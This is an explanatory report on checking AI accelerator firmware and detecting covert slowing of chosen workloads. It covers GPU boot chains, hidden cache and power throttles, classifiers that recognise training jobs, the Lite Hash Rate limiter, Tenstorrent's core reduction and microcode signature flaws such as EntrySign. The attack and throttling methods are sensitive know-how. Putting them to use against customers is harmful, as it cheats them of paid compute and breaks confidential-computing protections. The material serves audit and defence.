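# Auditing AI accelerator firmware and detecting silent workload deprioritisation

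## The code inside an AI accelerator and who controls it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Besides its arithmetic units, an accelerator contains a few small processors that start the chip, manage its memory and power, and protect its cryptographic keys. These processors run firmware, software inside a device that manages it at a level below the operating system. The chip vendor (the company that designs the accelerator) writes the firmware, signs it cryptographically and usually ships it only as binary files, so users cannot read it.

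Many of those people rent time on machines that a cloud provider owns or operates. The provider configures the hardware, which runs the vendor's code. The customer may want to know whether that code is genuine, what it does, and whether the job is getting the hardware the customer is billed for. These are separate questions, and it helps to see first where a job goes once the customer starts it.

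### One job, from program to silicon

Suppose a customer's program needs to multiply two large matrices on an NVIDIA GPU. The program calls CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface, which relies on software called a driver to translate between the program and the GPU. One part of the driver, the user-mode driver, runs inside the customer's program. The other part, the kernel driver, runs with the privileges of the kernel, the core of the operating system.

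*Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) traces what happens next. The user-mode driver turns the request into hardware commands and writes them to an area of memory called the pushbuffer. It adds an eight-byte entry to a queue, giving the address and length of the new commands. Then it writes the number of its channel (its own line to the GPU) to a register called the doorbell. The GPU fetches the commands and passes them to its compute or copy engines. These steps bypass the operating system to save time.

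The way the user-mode driver packs its commands is enough to affect timing. Yan and colleagues linked the lower launch overhead of newer CUDA releases to a smaller command stream and more efficient submission. Updating CUDA can therefore change a job's timing even when the chip and program stay the same.

The kernel driver does most of its work earlier, when the program starts. *VUDA* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) reconstructed this setup by intercepting driver calls and comparing memory contents with public definitions. The kernel driver creates the program's channels, binds them to a timeslice group, and adds the group to a runlist if it has work. The hardware gives each group on the runlist a slice of time in turn, during which the group's commands go to the streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic.

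Whoever fills in the runlist has some control over how much of the chip a job gets. *GCAPS* (2024) reports that on Tegra, NVIDIA's line of chips for embedded devices, the driver can assign priorities, and a group with a higher priority gets longer slices and more entries on the runlist. The latest Tegra driver that the researchers observed gave every group slices of the same length, but that was the driver's policy, and the hardware would also have accepted unequal slices.

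The firmware sits beneath both drivers. It normally takes no part in submitting a multiplication, but it sets the conditions under which the multiplication runs. The main piece runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP) and, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, initialises and manages the GPU. The developer Dave Airlie wrote that this firmware takes over nearly all of the GPU's initialisation and power management, in a note that Torvalds (2023) recorded in *Merge tag 'topic/nvidia-gsp-2023-11-03'* when accepting support for it into Linux. Power management includes clock speed, which affects every job on the chip.

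The silicon determines the rest, such as the number of multiprocessors and which controls exist. Some of these controls are undocumented. Xu and colleagues found one that divides groups of multiprocessors between graphics and compute work, and they could adjust the division while both were running.

A cloud also runs software above the driver that the customer doesn't control. The provider's cluster scheduler assigns each job to a machine and sets when it runs, and a hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

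### Microcode, signatures and roots of trust

Strictly speaking, microcode is the code that tells a processor how to carry out its own instructions, but GPU makers use the word more loosely. In the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, "ucode" means the firmware on the small Falcon controllers inside NVIDIA's GPUs, which handle initialisation, security and power. AMD's GPUs have similar controllers, one for the compute queues and another for power.

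A hash is a short number computed from a file. With a good hash function, changing one bit of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. To sign its firmware, the vendor uses a secret private key to compute a digital signature from the firmware's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the file, but cannot use that key to sign a different file.

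The code that checks firmware must itself be checked, and so on back to a root of trust, the component whose correctness everyone assumes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the root of trust on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations (the H100 is a Hopper chip) is a dedicated security processor. This processor starts from read-only memory inside the GPU, before any other firmware may run. It checks the next piece of code, which checks the piece after that.

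A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key approved exactly these bytes, not what the bytes do. Two chips with identical firmware can also behave differently if their settings differ. The same Linux kernel documentation describes "knobs", settings that change a device's behaviour without new firmware. They cover error correction, the splitting of one GPU into virtual GPUs, and the configuration of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

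A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. On a rented server, it is often a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts. Red Hat (2026) lists the requirements for extending this protection to a GPU. The GPU must support confidential computing, as NVIDIA's have since Hopper, and someone must start it in that mode. Its connection to the CPU must also be protected, and the customer must attest the GPU before use by checking a signed report of the code and settings it loaded.

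### What NVIDIA publishes and what it keeps closed

NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel modules since 2022. For Blackwell and later chips, it supports only these open modules, and its confidential computing works only with them. NVIDIA also publishes tools that customers can use to check an attestation report. One set is in a public repository, mostly under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A newer open-source kit, written in C++, succeeds the Python tools in that repository.

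The user-mode driver, including CUDA, is closed, as NVIDIA made clear when it released the kernel modules. The firmware, the chip's circuit design and the specifications of most of its control registers are also closed. A customer can therefore read the program that checks the GPU's report, but not the program inside the GPU that generates the report.

When NVIDIA opened the kernel modules, the Linux developer Hector Martin objected that the company had first moved most of the kernel driver into closed firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware*. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, the home page of a new open driver, similarly explains that most of the hardware internals that developers of its predecessor had to reverse-engineer now reside in the GSP firmware, which sits between the driver and the hardware. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware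 Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA describing a resource manager split between the CPU and the GSP. Martin's "most" is hard to check without the closed half, but code clearly moved from the driver into the firmware.

The open part is still useful because researchers can observe the closed parts through it. Yan and colleagues modified the open kernel driver to pause the closed user-mode driver at every write to the doorbell, and they read the commands from memory during the pause. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, instrumented the same open modules to study NVIDIA's confidential mode and decoded 1,588 types of command passing between the driver and the GSP.

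Gu and colleagues could not follow a command once it had entered the accelerator. They couldn't even determine which of two security processors writes the attestation report, because a talk at NVIDIA's own conference identified one and NVIDIA's patents identified the other. They think the answer makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. They are probably right, but their failure to settle the question shows how little an outsider can establish about this code.

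Even so, much depends on the open layer, as a driver that appeared in late 2026 shows. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) describes nvdriver, a replacement for NVIDIA's core kernel module that its developers wrote with AI-assisted reverse engineering. It leaves NVIDIA's closed user-mode software in place but removes limits on direct transfers between consumer GPUs, the number of video-encoding sessions and some kinds of virtualisation. On the Tesla V100, the card they tested most, the developers also raised the memory clock and report higher memory bandwidth and faster inference. The hardware was already capable of all this, but software had restricted it. Whoever controls the kernel driver can remove such limits, and could presumably impose them too.

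### Who can change what

An accelerator passes through several companies before a customer's job reaches it, and each has different powers over it.

| Party | What it can change | What it can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designer (here NVIDIA) | Circuits, boot code, signed firmware, closed drivers | Its own source code and designs, but not how a given cloud runs the chips |
| Foundry, which manufactures the chip | The physical circuits | The layout of the chip, not the firmware's source |
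| Board and server maker | Power supply, cooling, the server's management controller | Its own firmware and the board's sensors |
| Cloud provider | Host software, placement of jobs, device settings, choice among signed firmware releases | Logs and sensor readings for the whole fleet, not the firmware's source |
| Customer | Its own program, and on some rentals the driver too | Its own results and timings, and an attestation report where the service offers one |
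| Outside auditor | Nothing, as a rule | Public code, plus whatever the other parties agree or are obliged to show |

In Gu and colleagues' threat model for confidential computing, a hostile provider can rewrite the GPU's start-up firmware (the VBIOS), update its other firmware, move GPUs between virtual machines, or pull them out of the server. Signature checks should stop the chip from running anything that NVIDIA didn't sign, but the provider can still decide which chip a customer gets and what else happens on that machine.

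What a customer can control and see depends on what they rent. A customer who rents a whole GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine runs the kernel driver inside that virtual machine and can choose an open build of it. If the customer rents a container on a shared host, the provider runs the kernel driver. Someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model controls none of these layers, but can see the answers and how long they took.

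### Silent deprioritisation

Silent deprioritisation means giving a workload less compute, memory, bandwidth or scheduling priority than agreed, without telling its owner. Interrupting a workload doesn't break the agreement if the provider sold the capacity as cheap and interruptible. If a contract specifies the number of GPUs but not their clock speed or bandwidth, it's unclear what would count as a shortfall in either.

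Deprioritisation is hard to notice because the job still returns correct answers. A training run that takes eleven days instead of ten looks the same as one slowed by a busy cluster. By contrast, *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports a fault that any test of the model would reveal. University of Toronto researchers showed that flipping a single bit in GPU memory could cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

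Jobs also slow down for innocent reasons. A GPU lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot or draws too much power. Vendors document this, and NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool shows the reason when it happens, so it counts as disclosed throttling as long as the provider lets the customer see the readings. But those readings come from the chip and its software, and anyone who wanted to hide a slowdown might well put it in the same power-management code.

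Ordinary contention occurs when jobs sharing hardware interfere with each other, without anyone having chosen which job suffers. It can be severe. Xu and colleagues ran a driving-perception model alongside graphics rendering on one GPU and found that 80.1% of the model's inferences exceeded their time budget. When they gave each workload its own part of the chip, none did, and the rendering still maintained 60 frames per second. A customer who saw only the first figure could easily have suspected that someone was deliberately slowing the model.

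Deprioritisation delays a customer's answers without changing them. A provider can also serve a cheaper model than the customer asked for, either a smaller one or the same one with its numbers rounded more coarsely. This changes what the machine computes, so the customer can look for it in the answers.

### Authenticity, behaviour and service

Someone who wants to check an accelerator in another company's data centre is really asking three questions:

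- Authenticity: is the code on the chip the vendor's own, unaltered?
- Behaviour: what does that code do, including under conditions that the vendor never mentions?
- Service: did this customer's job get the hardware that its owner was due?

Signatures and hashes can verify that firmware is authentic, but not what it does. A customer who rents eight GPUs for a month of training might receive a valid attestation report in which every hash matches NVIDIA's published values. The firmware could still contain a rule that lowers the memory clock whenever a job looks like large-scale training. NVIDIA openly imposed a comparable restriction on cryptocurrency mining in 2021. If NVIDIA's engineers wrote such a rule, NVIDIA would have signed it with the rest of the firmware, and the hashes would match because the published values were computed from code that included it.

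Even if an auditor has read every line of the firmware and confirmed that it contains no such rule, the provider can still slow the job by setting a low power cap on those eight boards or by running the job on machines with a congested network. The firmware would apply the cap as designed, so the job could run late even though the code is authentic and works correctly.

Confidential computing doesn't close this gap. It protects the secrecy and integrity of a customer's data, but Gu and colleagues put availability outside its scope, so an operator who controls the host can still deny service at will. An operator who can stop a job can presumably also run it at 90% of its normal speed.

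## How a chosen workload can be slowed

To slow one customer's job without slowing the others, someone first has to identify it. A cloud provider can usually do this easily because its scheduler records which account started each job. The chip itself doesn't have that record, so if the vendor wanted to slow certain jobs from inside the chip, its code would have to recognise them by their behaviour, or someone outside would have to send it a signal.

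The holding back can happen at several layers, which differ in who controls them and in what a customer might notice.

| Layer | How it slows a job | Who controls it | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud queue | The job starts later or stops more often | Cloud provider | Waiting times that the customer can record; the reasons are in the provider's logs |
| Hypervisor | The virtual machine gets less CPU time, so the GPU waits for data | Cloud provider | Idle periods on the GPU; Linux can show the lost CPU time, but the figure comes from the hypervisor |
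| GPU time slices | Other programs get longer or more frequent turns | Whoever runs the kernel driver | Gaps in the job's progress |
| GPU partitions | The job reaches only some of the multiprocessors | Whoever runs the kernel driver or configures the device | Less work done at once, sometimes a lower core count |
| Clock and power limits | Every step takes longer | Cloud provider, within limits that the vendor's firmware sets | Clock and power readings from the chip itself |
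| Disabled cores | The chip has fewer arithmetic units | Chip vendor | A lower core count for every job on the chip |
| Memory bandwidth and cache | Data arrives late | Chip vendor, and the provider where it can set the memory clock | Some kinds of computation slow down and others don't |
| Network bandwidth | GPUs wait for each other | Cloud provider | Slow exchanges between GPUs that each run at normal speed |

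### Queues, time slices and clocks

Providers already slow some customers' jobs for commercial reasons. *Strategic Throttling in Large Cloud Computing Platforms* models a provider that divides its capacity into tiers and throttles the lower ones, so that customers choose among contracts with different speeds and risks of interruption. Customers in the lower tiers know they are buying slower service, but the scheduler works the same way regardless of the contract, so a provider could also put a full-price job in a slow tier.

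Besides sharing out time through the runlist, NVIDIA's GPUs have been able to run several programs on separate sets of cores since 2013 and to interrupt a running program at a fine grain since 2016, according to Bakita and Anderson in *The Advantage of the GPU as a Real-Time AI Accelerator*. They complain that NVIDIA has sometimes been slow to document such features or to give programmers a way to use them. An interrupted program resumes where it stopped, so its owner sees only a gap. Gaps are normal on a GPU shared by several customers, but they would need explaining on a GPU rented whole by one customer.

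A clock limit is easier to see, provided that somebody checks the clock speed as well as utilisation. The matt.sh blog post *cloud gpu thermal throttling* describes a rented GPU that showed 100% utilisation while running at about 510 MHz instead of its default 1,755 MHz. Utilisation is the share of time in which the GPU has any work, so a chip running at less than a third of its normal speed can still look fully busy. This GPU had reached 88°C, and the slowdown was not deliberate. A deliberate clock limit would produce the same high utilisation and low clock speed without the heat.

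A provider can use a power limit to slow one kind of job without having to identify which jobs are of that kind. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises an earlier study of cloud data centres, in which training left only about 3% of headroom below the maximum power rating because its power peaks all come at the same moment. Inference (running a finished model) left about 21%. Capping a whole row of servers at 10% below its rating would therefore probably slow training and leave most inference unaffected. The provider could describe the cap, perhaps truthfully, as an energy-saving measure.

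### Throttles in the memory system

The subtlest limits would sit in hardware, below any setting software controls. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose throttles inside a GPU's memory system to slow dangerous AI, and simulate them on a model of NVIDIA's A100. The most effective throttles act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the GPU's multiprocessors share.

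The effect of such a throttle depends on the job. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill) and then writes its answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill reuses the same data many times, so it needs a large cache, but it has plenty of arithmetic to do while data is in transit. Decode does little arithmetic and spends much of its time waiting for data.

In the simulation, making the L2 cache eight times slower to respond cut decode speed by 80% and prefill speed by 3%. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size instead cut prefill speed by 80% and decode speed by 3%. Each cache throttle needs only about 5,000 to 11,000 flip-flops (one-bit storage cells), which is negligible on a chip of this size. The slowest throttle takes about 80,000 clock cycles to reach its full effect. At the A100's 1,410 MHz, that is 57 microseconds, although the paper gives the time as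 50 milliseconds.

In this design no software can read or change the setting. A customer would see normal clock speeds and a full set of cores, but the job would run slowly. Nobody has shown that a shipped chip contains such a throttle, but building one wouldn't take unusual engineering, since the cache control resembles one that Intel already offers on its CPUs. A benchmark that timed cache accesses would expose the throttle at once if it were always on, but would miss it if it came on only for the target job. Ma and Forzani leave the trigger's design to others, and suggest either a classifier on the chip or a cryptographically signed message from an outside authority.

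### Recognising the job

A classifier can identify AI training without seeing the program or its data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained one on nine readings from NVIDIA's standard management library, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the data-centre B200. The classifier told AI training apart from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, and did almost as well with only five seconds of readings. Part of the signal is hard to remove, even by encrypting the job's memory, because training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. The extra computation is needed to work out how to change the model.

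The classifier's remaining errors would make it harder to slow jobs secretly. It mistook about 3% of other work for training. If one job in a hundred on a fleet is a target, then out of 10,000 jobs, a classifier this good would catch 99 of the 100 targets, but it would also slow about 300 of the 9,900 other jobs, and any of their owners might complain. Waiting for several positive results before slowing a job would help, though a job that looks like training once will probably look like it again.

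Finer distinctions between workloads have required more overhead. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier system, WAVE, which used 24 detailed performance counters to tell families of inference workloads apart with 87–93% accuracy. The profiling tool it relied on made jobs at least 13 times slower, which any customer would notice. Firmware could perhaps read the same counters with less overhead.

Power draw alone can also be enough to identify the type of workload. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. The most recognisable moment is when training updates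 the model's weights. Memory bandwidth limits that step, so the arithmetic units are less active and the power dips. Most of the useful signal lay below 20 kHz, and keeping only one sample in 256 hardly changed the result. Gargiulo and Kulp intended the method for outside inspectors, but a chip's own power-management firmware also has to track power, so it may well have access to a similar signal.

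A customer could try to disguise its jobs. The hardest disguises lowered detection to 43–87% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to 48–88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, though Gargiulo and Kulp then added a special rule that restored it to at least 98%. Their disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, which is probably more than a secret slowdown would. A follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), includes a detector built without any examples of training workloads. A vendor could use the same idea to slow whatever doesn't resemble approved work, without knowing in advance what the target looks like.

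Even another user on the same machine, with none of the provider's privileges, can recognise jobs from timing. In *PAGE404* (2026), a spy program timed the movement of memory pages for about eight seconds and identified the victim's CUDA application with nearly 94% accuracy. Its fingerprints of particular language models were 72% accurate when tested across cloud providers. *NVBleed* (2025) combined delays on NVLink with traffic counters. Its F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications, were above 92% on an NVIDIA DGX machine and above 97% on Google Cloud. The tasks differ too much to rank these percentages. A provider or vendor has better access than any of these attackers.

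None of these experiments involved distinguishing one company's training run from another's, which a slowdown aimed at a single customer would require. A chip vendor might find it easier to identify the customer's chips by serial number, since it knows which chips it sold to whom.

### Lite Hash Rate

NVIDIA put both steps into a product in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners, who earn coins by computing enormous numbers of hashes, were buying graphics cards that NVIDIA wanted to sell to gamers. In February, NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut its hash rate by around 50%. The same post introduced a separate line of cards for miners.

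Ethereum mining was easy to target because it consists almost entirely of random memory accesses, unlike games and even other computing, as Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*. He hadn't seen the limiter affect anything else. It didn't slow all mining, either. According to The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021), an RTX 3060 shown computing 45 million hashes per second in a March screenshot was mining Conflux, another cryptocurrency. Several news sites had taken the screenshot as evidence that Chinese miners had cracked the limiter. The same article showed RTX 3060 cards with the limit reaching 25 million. Notebookcheck put the card's unrestricted speed on Ethereum at 45 to 50 million, so the limiter reduced it by 44% to 50%.

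NVIDIA also made the limit hard to remove. Its spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the silicon and the card's firmware (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia*, 2021). Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining expert whom The Block consulted, thought bypassing it would require NVIDIA's private signing key. The signature check that protects owners from tampered firmware thus also kept them from removing a restriction they didn't want. But some RTX 3060 owners were soon able to bypass the limit because of NVIDIA's own mistake (TechRadar, *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*).

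In May NVIDIA extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling writes in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that boxes and shop listings would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate", because these models had originally sold at full speed, and that cards people already owned would not change. Smith adds that the new cards' firmware required a minimum driver version, so their owners couldn't go back to drivers without the limiter.

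NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate limit shows that a vendor can recognise one kind of computation on cards it has sold and halve that computation's speed, but not that it could do so secretly. NVIDIA announced the limit and could hardly have hidden it, because miners constantly watch their hash rate and know what a given card should reach. A company training a new model has no comparable figure for how fast its training should run.

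### Tenstorrent's missing cores

A firmware update can also disable part of a card that a customer already owns. Tenstorrent sold its Blackhole p150 AI accelerator with 140 Tensix cores, the units that do the arithmetic. According to Tenstorrent's firmware release notes, *v19.5.0*, new cards would have 120 cores from January 2026, and the update would reduce existing cards to 120 as well, so that other software could treat them all alike. Typical workloads would lose about 1–2% of their performance, according to the notes.

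Losing 20 of 140 cores is a 14% cut. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Jim Keller's Tenstorrent is downgrading Blackhole p150 cards* that the theoretical speed on the product pages fell by the same proportion, from 774 to 664 trillion operations per second. The fast memory attached to the cores also fell by 14%, from 210 MB in Tenstorrent's older *Specifications/Requirements* to 180 MB in its current *Blackhole™ PCIe Cards*.

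The two percentages are compatible. Suppose the number of cores limits a job for a fraction *f* of its running time, and something else, such as memory bandwidth, limits it for the rest. Going from 140 cores to 120 stretches only the first part, by a factor of 140/120, so the whole job takes 1 + *f*/6 times as long. A 1–2% loss of speed means *f* is between about 6% and 12%. A job limited by the number of cores all the time would lose the full 14%. Tenstorrent's claim therefore implies that typical workloads seldom keep 140 cores busy. That is plausible, and one user on the company's Discord server asked whether its software had ever made full use of them. But the release notes don't name the workloads behind the 1–2% figure.

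Tenstorrent told its customers about the cut in cores by email and gave uniformity as the only reason. Owners could decline the update, but they would miss later features. The change is easy to see because programs have a smaller grid of cores available, and some need rewriting. The same release notes have a single line on a proportionally larger cut, which lowered the power limit on Galaxy systems from 170 W to 130 W, or by 24%, to stay within what the system could supply. The notes include no estimate of the effect on speed.

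Neither change singles out a workload. A later release added a more flexible control, which Tenstorrent's *v19.12.0* calls a kernel throttler. (A kernel here is a program running on the accelerator's cores, not an operating system kernel.) It acts when the chip's clock has already dropped to its lowest setting, and the name of one of its options, "stop-NOPs frequency", suggests it works by inserting instructions that do nothing. If so, a job could slow down further while the clock reading stayed the same. The throttler is off by default, but a message to the chip can switch it on at any time, and a stored setting can keep it on through reboots and firmware updates.

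Tenstorrent provides ways to notice this. The chip's telemetry shows how the throttler is set. Since Tenstorrent's *v19.8.0*, the firmware has also counted how often each throttler has acted, although the same interface can freeze or clear the count. *v19.13.0* added readings that distinguish the features a firmware version has from those currently switched on. But these readings come from the same controller that sets the clock and voltage, according to Zephyr Project's *Infinitely Scalable Blackhole™ PCIe Boards*.

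### Known cases of covert slowing

There appears to be no documented case of a cloud provider or chip vendor covertly slowing particular AI customers. The nearest reports are complaints about a model service in general. For example, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Quietly Reduced Thinking Power Without User Notice* describes users of Anthropic's models who found that answers had become slower, less sharp and sometimes incomplete, without any announcement.

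The Decoder's *AWS reportedly faces customer frustration over Anthropic usage limits* covers rationing on Amazon's cloud. Customers knew about the limits, and only the reason for them was disputed. People inside the company had reportedly called its capacity problems a "disaster", while a spokesperson denied that capacity was the cause and said the limits ensured "fair access".

Vendors do sometimes slow their products without telling customers at the time, as Apple did with iPhones that had ageing batteries. No such case is known in AI, but this is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a small slowdown looks like an ordinary delay and few customers have anything to compare their job's speed with.

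## How firmware and microcode are signed and loaded

To hide a slowdown in an accelerator's firmware, someone has to get the chip to run the altered code. The main obstacle is secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the next stage's signature before running it. A rented server also contains a CPU and a management controller that load their own signed code, and a failure in either can affect the GPU.

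### How an H100 starts

The H100's root of trust, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), starts running its read-only code as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the server's CPU. Some boards also have a security chip outside the GPU, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736 controller. They cite a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer for the order of the chain of trust, which starts with the external chip, if there is one, followed by the FSP, the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2).

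The FSP's read-only code checks the rest of the FSP's firmware before running it. The external chip, if present, checks the same firmware independently, so an attacker would have to defeat both checks.

The GSP's firmware usually comes with the driver. It consists of the resource manager (GSP-RM), which manages the GPU once it is running, and a smaller program called the First Mutable Code (FMC), which loads GSP-RM. The driver puts both in ordinary system memory and sends the FSP a message containing the FMC's address, a hash, an RSA public key and a signature. The FSP copies the FMC and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the FMC runs, copies GSP-RM into the GPU's own memory, checks it there and starts it.

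Both steps copy the code before checking it, because whoever controls the host can overwrite ordinary system memory at any moment. If the FSP checked the FMC there and copied it afterwards, the host could swap in other code between the check and the copy.

| Code | What checks it | Which key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The FSP's read-only code | Nothing, since it is part of the chip | None |
| The rest of the FSP's firmware | The FSP's read-only code, and the external chip where there is one | Presumably NVIDIA's |
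| FMC | The FSP | A public key that arrives with the FMC |
| GSP-RM | The FMC | NVIDIA's |
| SEC2's firmware | Apparently the GSP | Unknown, because this step happens out of sight inside the chip |

The public key in the third row arrives with the code, so it can't authenticate the code by itself. An attacker could sign malicious code with their own private key and send the matching public key. The FSP must therefore compare the key with something it already holds, most likely a hash of NVIDIA's key stored permanently in the chip. The Linux kernel documentation doesn't describe this comparison. NVIDIA has almost certainly included one, since secure boot would be useless without it, but outsiders can't easily check how well it works. AMD implemented the equivalent step incorrectly in its CPUs for years.

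The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so whoever runs the driver also chooses the GSP release, as long as the chip accepts it. When a whole GPU is attached to a confidential virtual machine, the customer runs the driver.

### Ampere and Blackwell

Start-up was more complicated on Ampere, the generation before Hopper. The chain began in SEC2's read-only memory. SEC2 then ran a program called Booter, which loaded GSP-RM. The driver had to extract further code from the card's start-up firmware and run several programs in the right order on two processors. On Hopper, the driver waits for the FSP to finish starting up, sends it one message and receives a reply reporting success or an error.

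A developer writing an open driver for Ampere had to understand the order of the stages, whereas on Hopper most of that sequence takes place inside the GPU. Hopper's host software therefore has fewer steps to get wrong or interfere with, but outsiders also have less to observe.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, Blackwell starts like Hopper, without SEC2. But Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's own driver suggesting that, from Blackwell on, SEC2 can also start the GSP, by a process much like the FSP's. Both accounts could be right if only some Blackwell chips use SEC2 this way. Which processor starts the GSP makes little difference to a customer, since NVIDIA controls both SEC2 and the FSP.

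### A GPU that loads unchecked firmware

Arm's Mali GPUs are common in phones, and each newer one contains a microcontroller that schedules tasks and manages memory. The operating system's driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file, and *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that nothing verifies a signature on that file.

Hasan summarises an earlier attack called MOLE, in which someone who already controlled the operating system replaced the GPU's firmware with their own. The attacker could copy data out of the GPU's protected memory at more than 40 MB per second, or change an AI model's results, with negligible effect on speed. The controller that runs this firmware also schedules the GPU's tasks, so altered firmware could presumably delay chosen tasks too.

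FAARM, Hasan's proposed defence, loads the firmware through the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm CPU. In one uninterrupted sequence, the monitor checks the vendor's signature, confirms that the version isn't an old one, and locks the memory so that nobody can overwrite the firmware afterwards. Without the lock, an attacker could let the monitor approve genuine firmware and then replace it just before it ran. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, and the H100 guards against it by copying the firmware before checking it.

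In Hasan's tests, FAARM rejected altered firmware and blocked later attempts to overwrite the firmware, and each check took 1.34 milliseconds on average. The tests ran in an emulation on Google's Colab cloud service, not on a Mali chip, so the timing on a real phone could be quite different. The design also assumes that the hardware can lock the controller's memory, which an emulation can't test. Hasan writes that GPU controllers typically load firmware without integrity checks, but the H100 does check its firmware.

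### Old versions and stolen keys

When a vendor corrects a fault in its firmware, the faulty release still has a valid signature, so an attacker with enough access could reinstall it and then exploit the fault. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, reported an exploit for one kind of fault, a buffer overflow, in servers' start-up firmware. A buffer overflow is an ordinary programming error that lets input spill into neighbouring memory.

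Rollback protection prevents this by making the device record the newest version it has accepted. The record has to be stored where an attacker can't reset it, such as in fuses that the chip can burn but never restore. FAARM keeps its version counter in storage that only the secure monitor can reach, and accepts firmware only if its version number is higher than the last accepted one. Taken literally, that rule would also reject the current version at the next start-up, because the Mali controller reloads its firmware each time. The rule should instead accept any version number at least as high as the last accepted one.

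Rollback protection also prevents an owner from going back to an older version if a new release turns out to be slower or less stable. Vendors can reduce this problem by raising the minimum version only for security fixes. The Linux kernel documentation on the FSP doesn't mention a version check on the H100, so we can't tell from it how far back a provider could go. A customer can still check the firmware version in the GPU's attestation report and refuse an old one.

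A stolen private key is worse than an old version, because the thief can sign anything. The vendor then has to revoke the key so that every device stops accepting it. A customer's computer checking an attestation report can query an NVIDIA service online to find out whether a certificate is still valid. A chip that is just starting has no network connection, so it needs a spare key already built in and some permanent way to disable the old one. Revoking a key also invalidates every legitimate release signed with it, so the vendor must sign replacements before the devices need them.

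### Microcode in the host's CPU

CPU vendors build most of a processor's microcode into the chip and correct mistakes through small signed updates. An update disappears when the power goes off, so the server's start-up firmware or operating system must reload it at every start. This software tells the CPU where the update is in memory, and the CPU checks the signature before applying it. A virtual machine can't normally update the physical CPU's microcode, so on a rented server the provider decides which of the vendor's updates to install.

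The CPU matters to a GPU customer because the GPU can't protect the customer's work alone. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential computing works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. The virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the GPU, and it has full authority to configure the GPU. If an attacker gets into the virtual machine, the GPU will execute the attacker's commands as if they came from the customer. A slow CPU can also delay the GPU's work.

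Google's security researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in AMD's signature check on microcode, in February 2025 and published the details a month later in *Zen and the Art of Microcode Hacking*. The flaw affected AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors, and AMD later added Zen 5 to the list. The EPYC 9634 processors in Gu and colleagues' test server are Zen 4.

As on the H100, the public key arrives with the update. The CPU computes a short value from the public key and compares it with one stored in the chip. This step needed a hash function, but AMD used AES-CMAC, which authenticates messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows that secret key can construct different inputs with the same result, which a good hash function makes impractical. Every affected CPU had to contain the secret key, and AMD had used an example key published by NIST, the US standards agency.

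So the researchers could make a CPU accept microcode that AMD had never seen, without stealing AMD's private key. To demonstrate this, they changed the CPU's random-number instruction so that it always returned 4. Software relies on random numbers to make encryption keys, so predictable numbers could let an attacker guess a customer's keys. Someone could presumably also have used the flaw to make selected instructions slower.

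Loading such microcode required the highest privileges on the host. The flaw is more serious for confidential computing, which is meant to protect customers from the host's operator, who has those privileges. It is less serious on an ordinary computer, where anyone with those privileges already controls the machine.

AMD replaced the weak function with a secure one. It also updated the security processor inside its CPUs so that the corrected check is in place before anyone can load altered microcode. The provider has to install these updates, and the customer can look for them in the CPU's attestation report.

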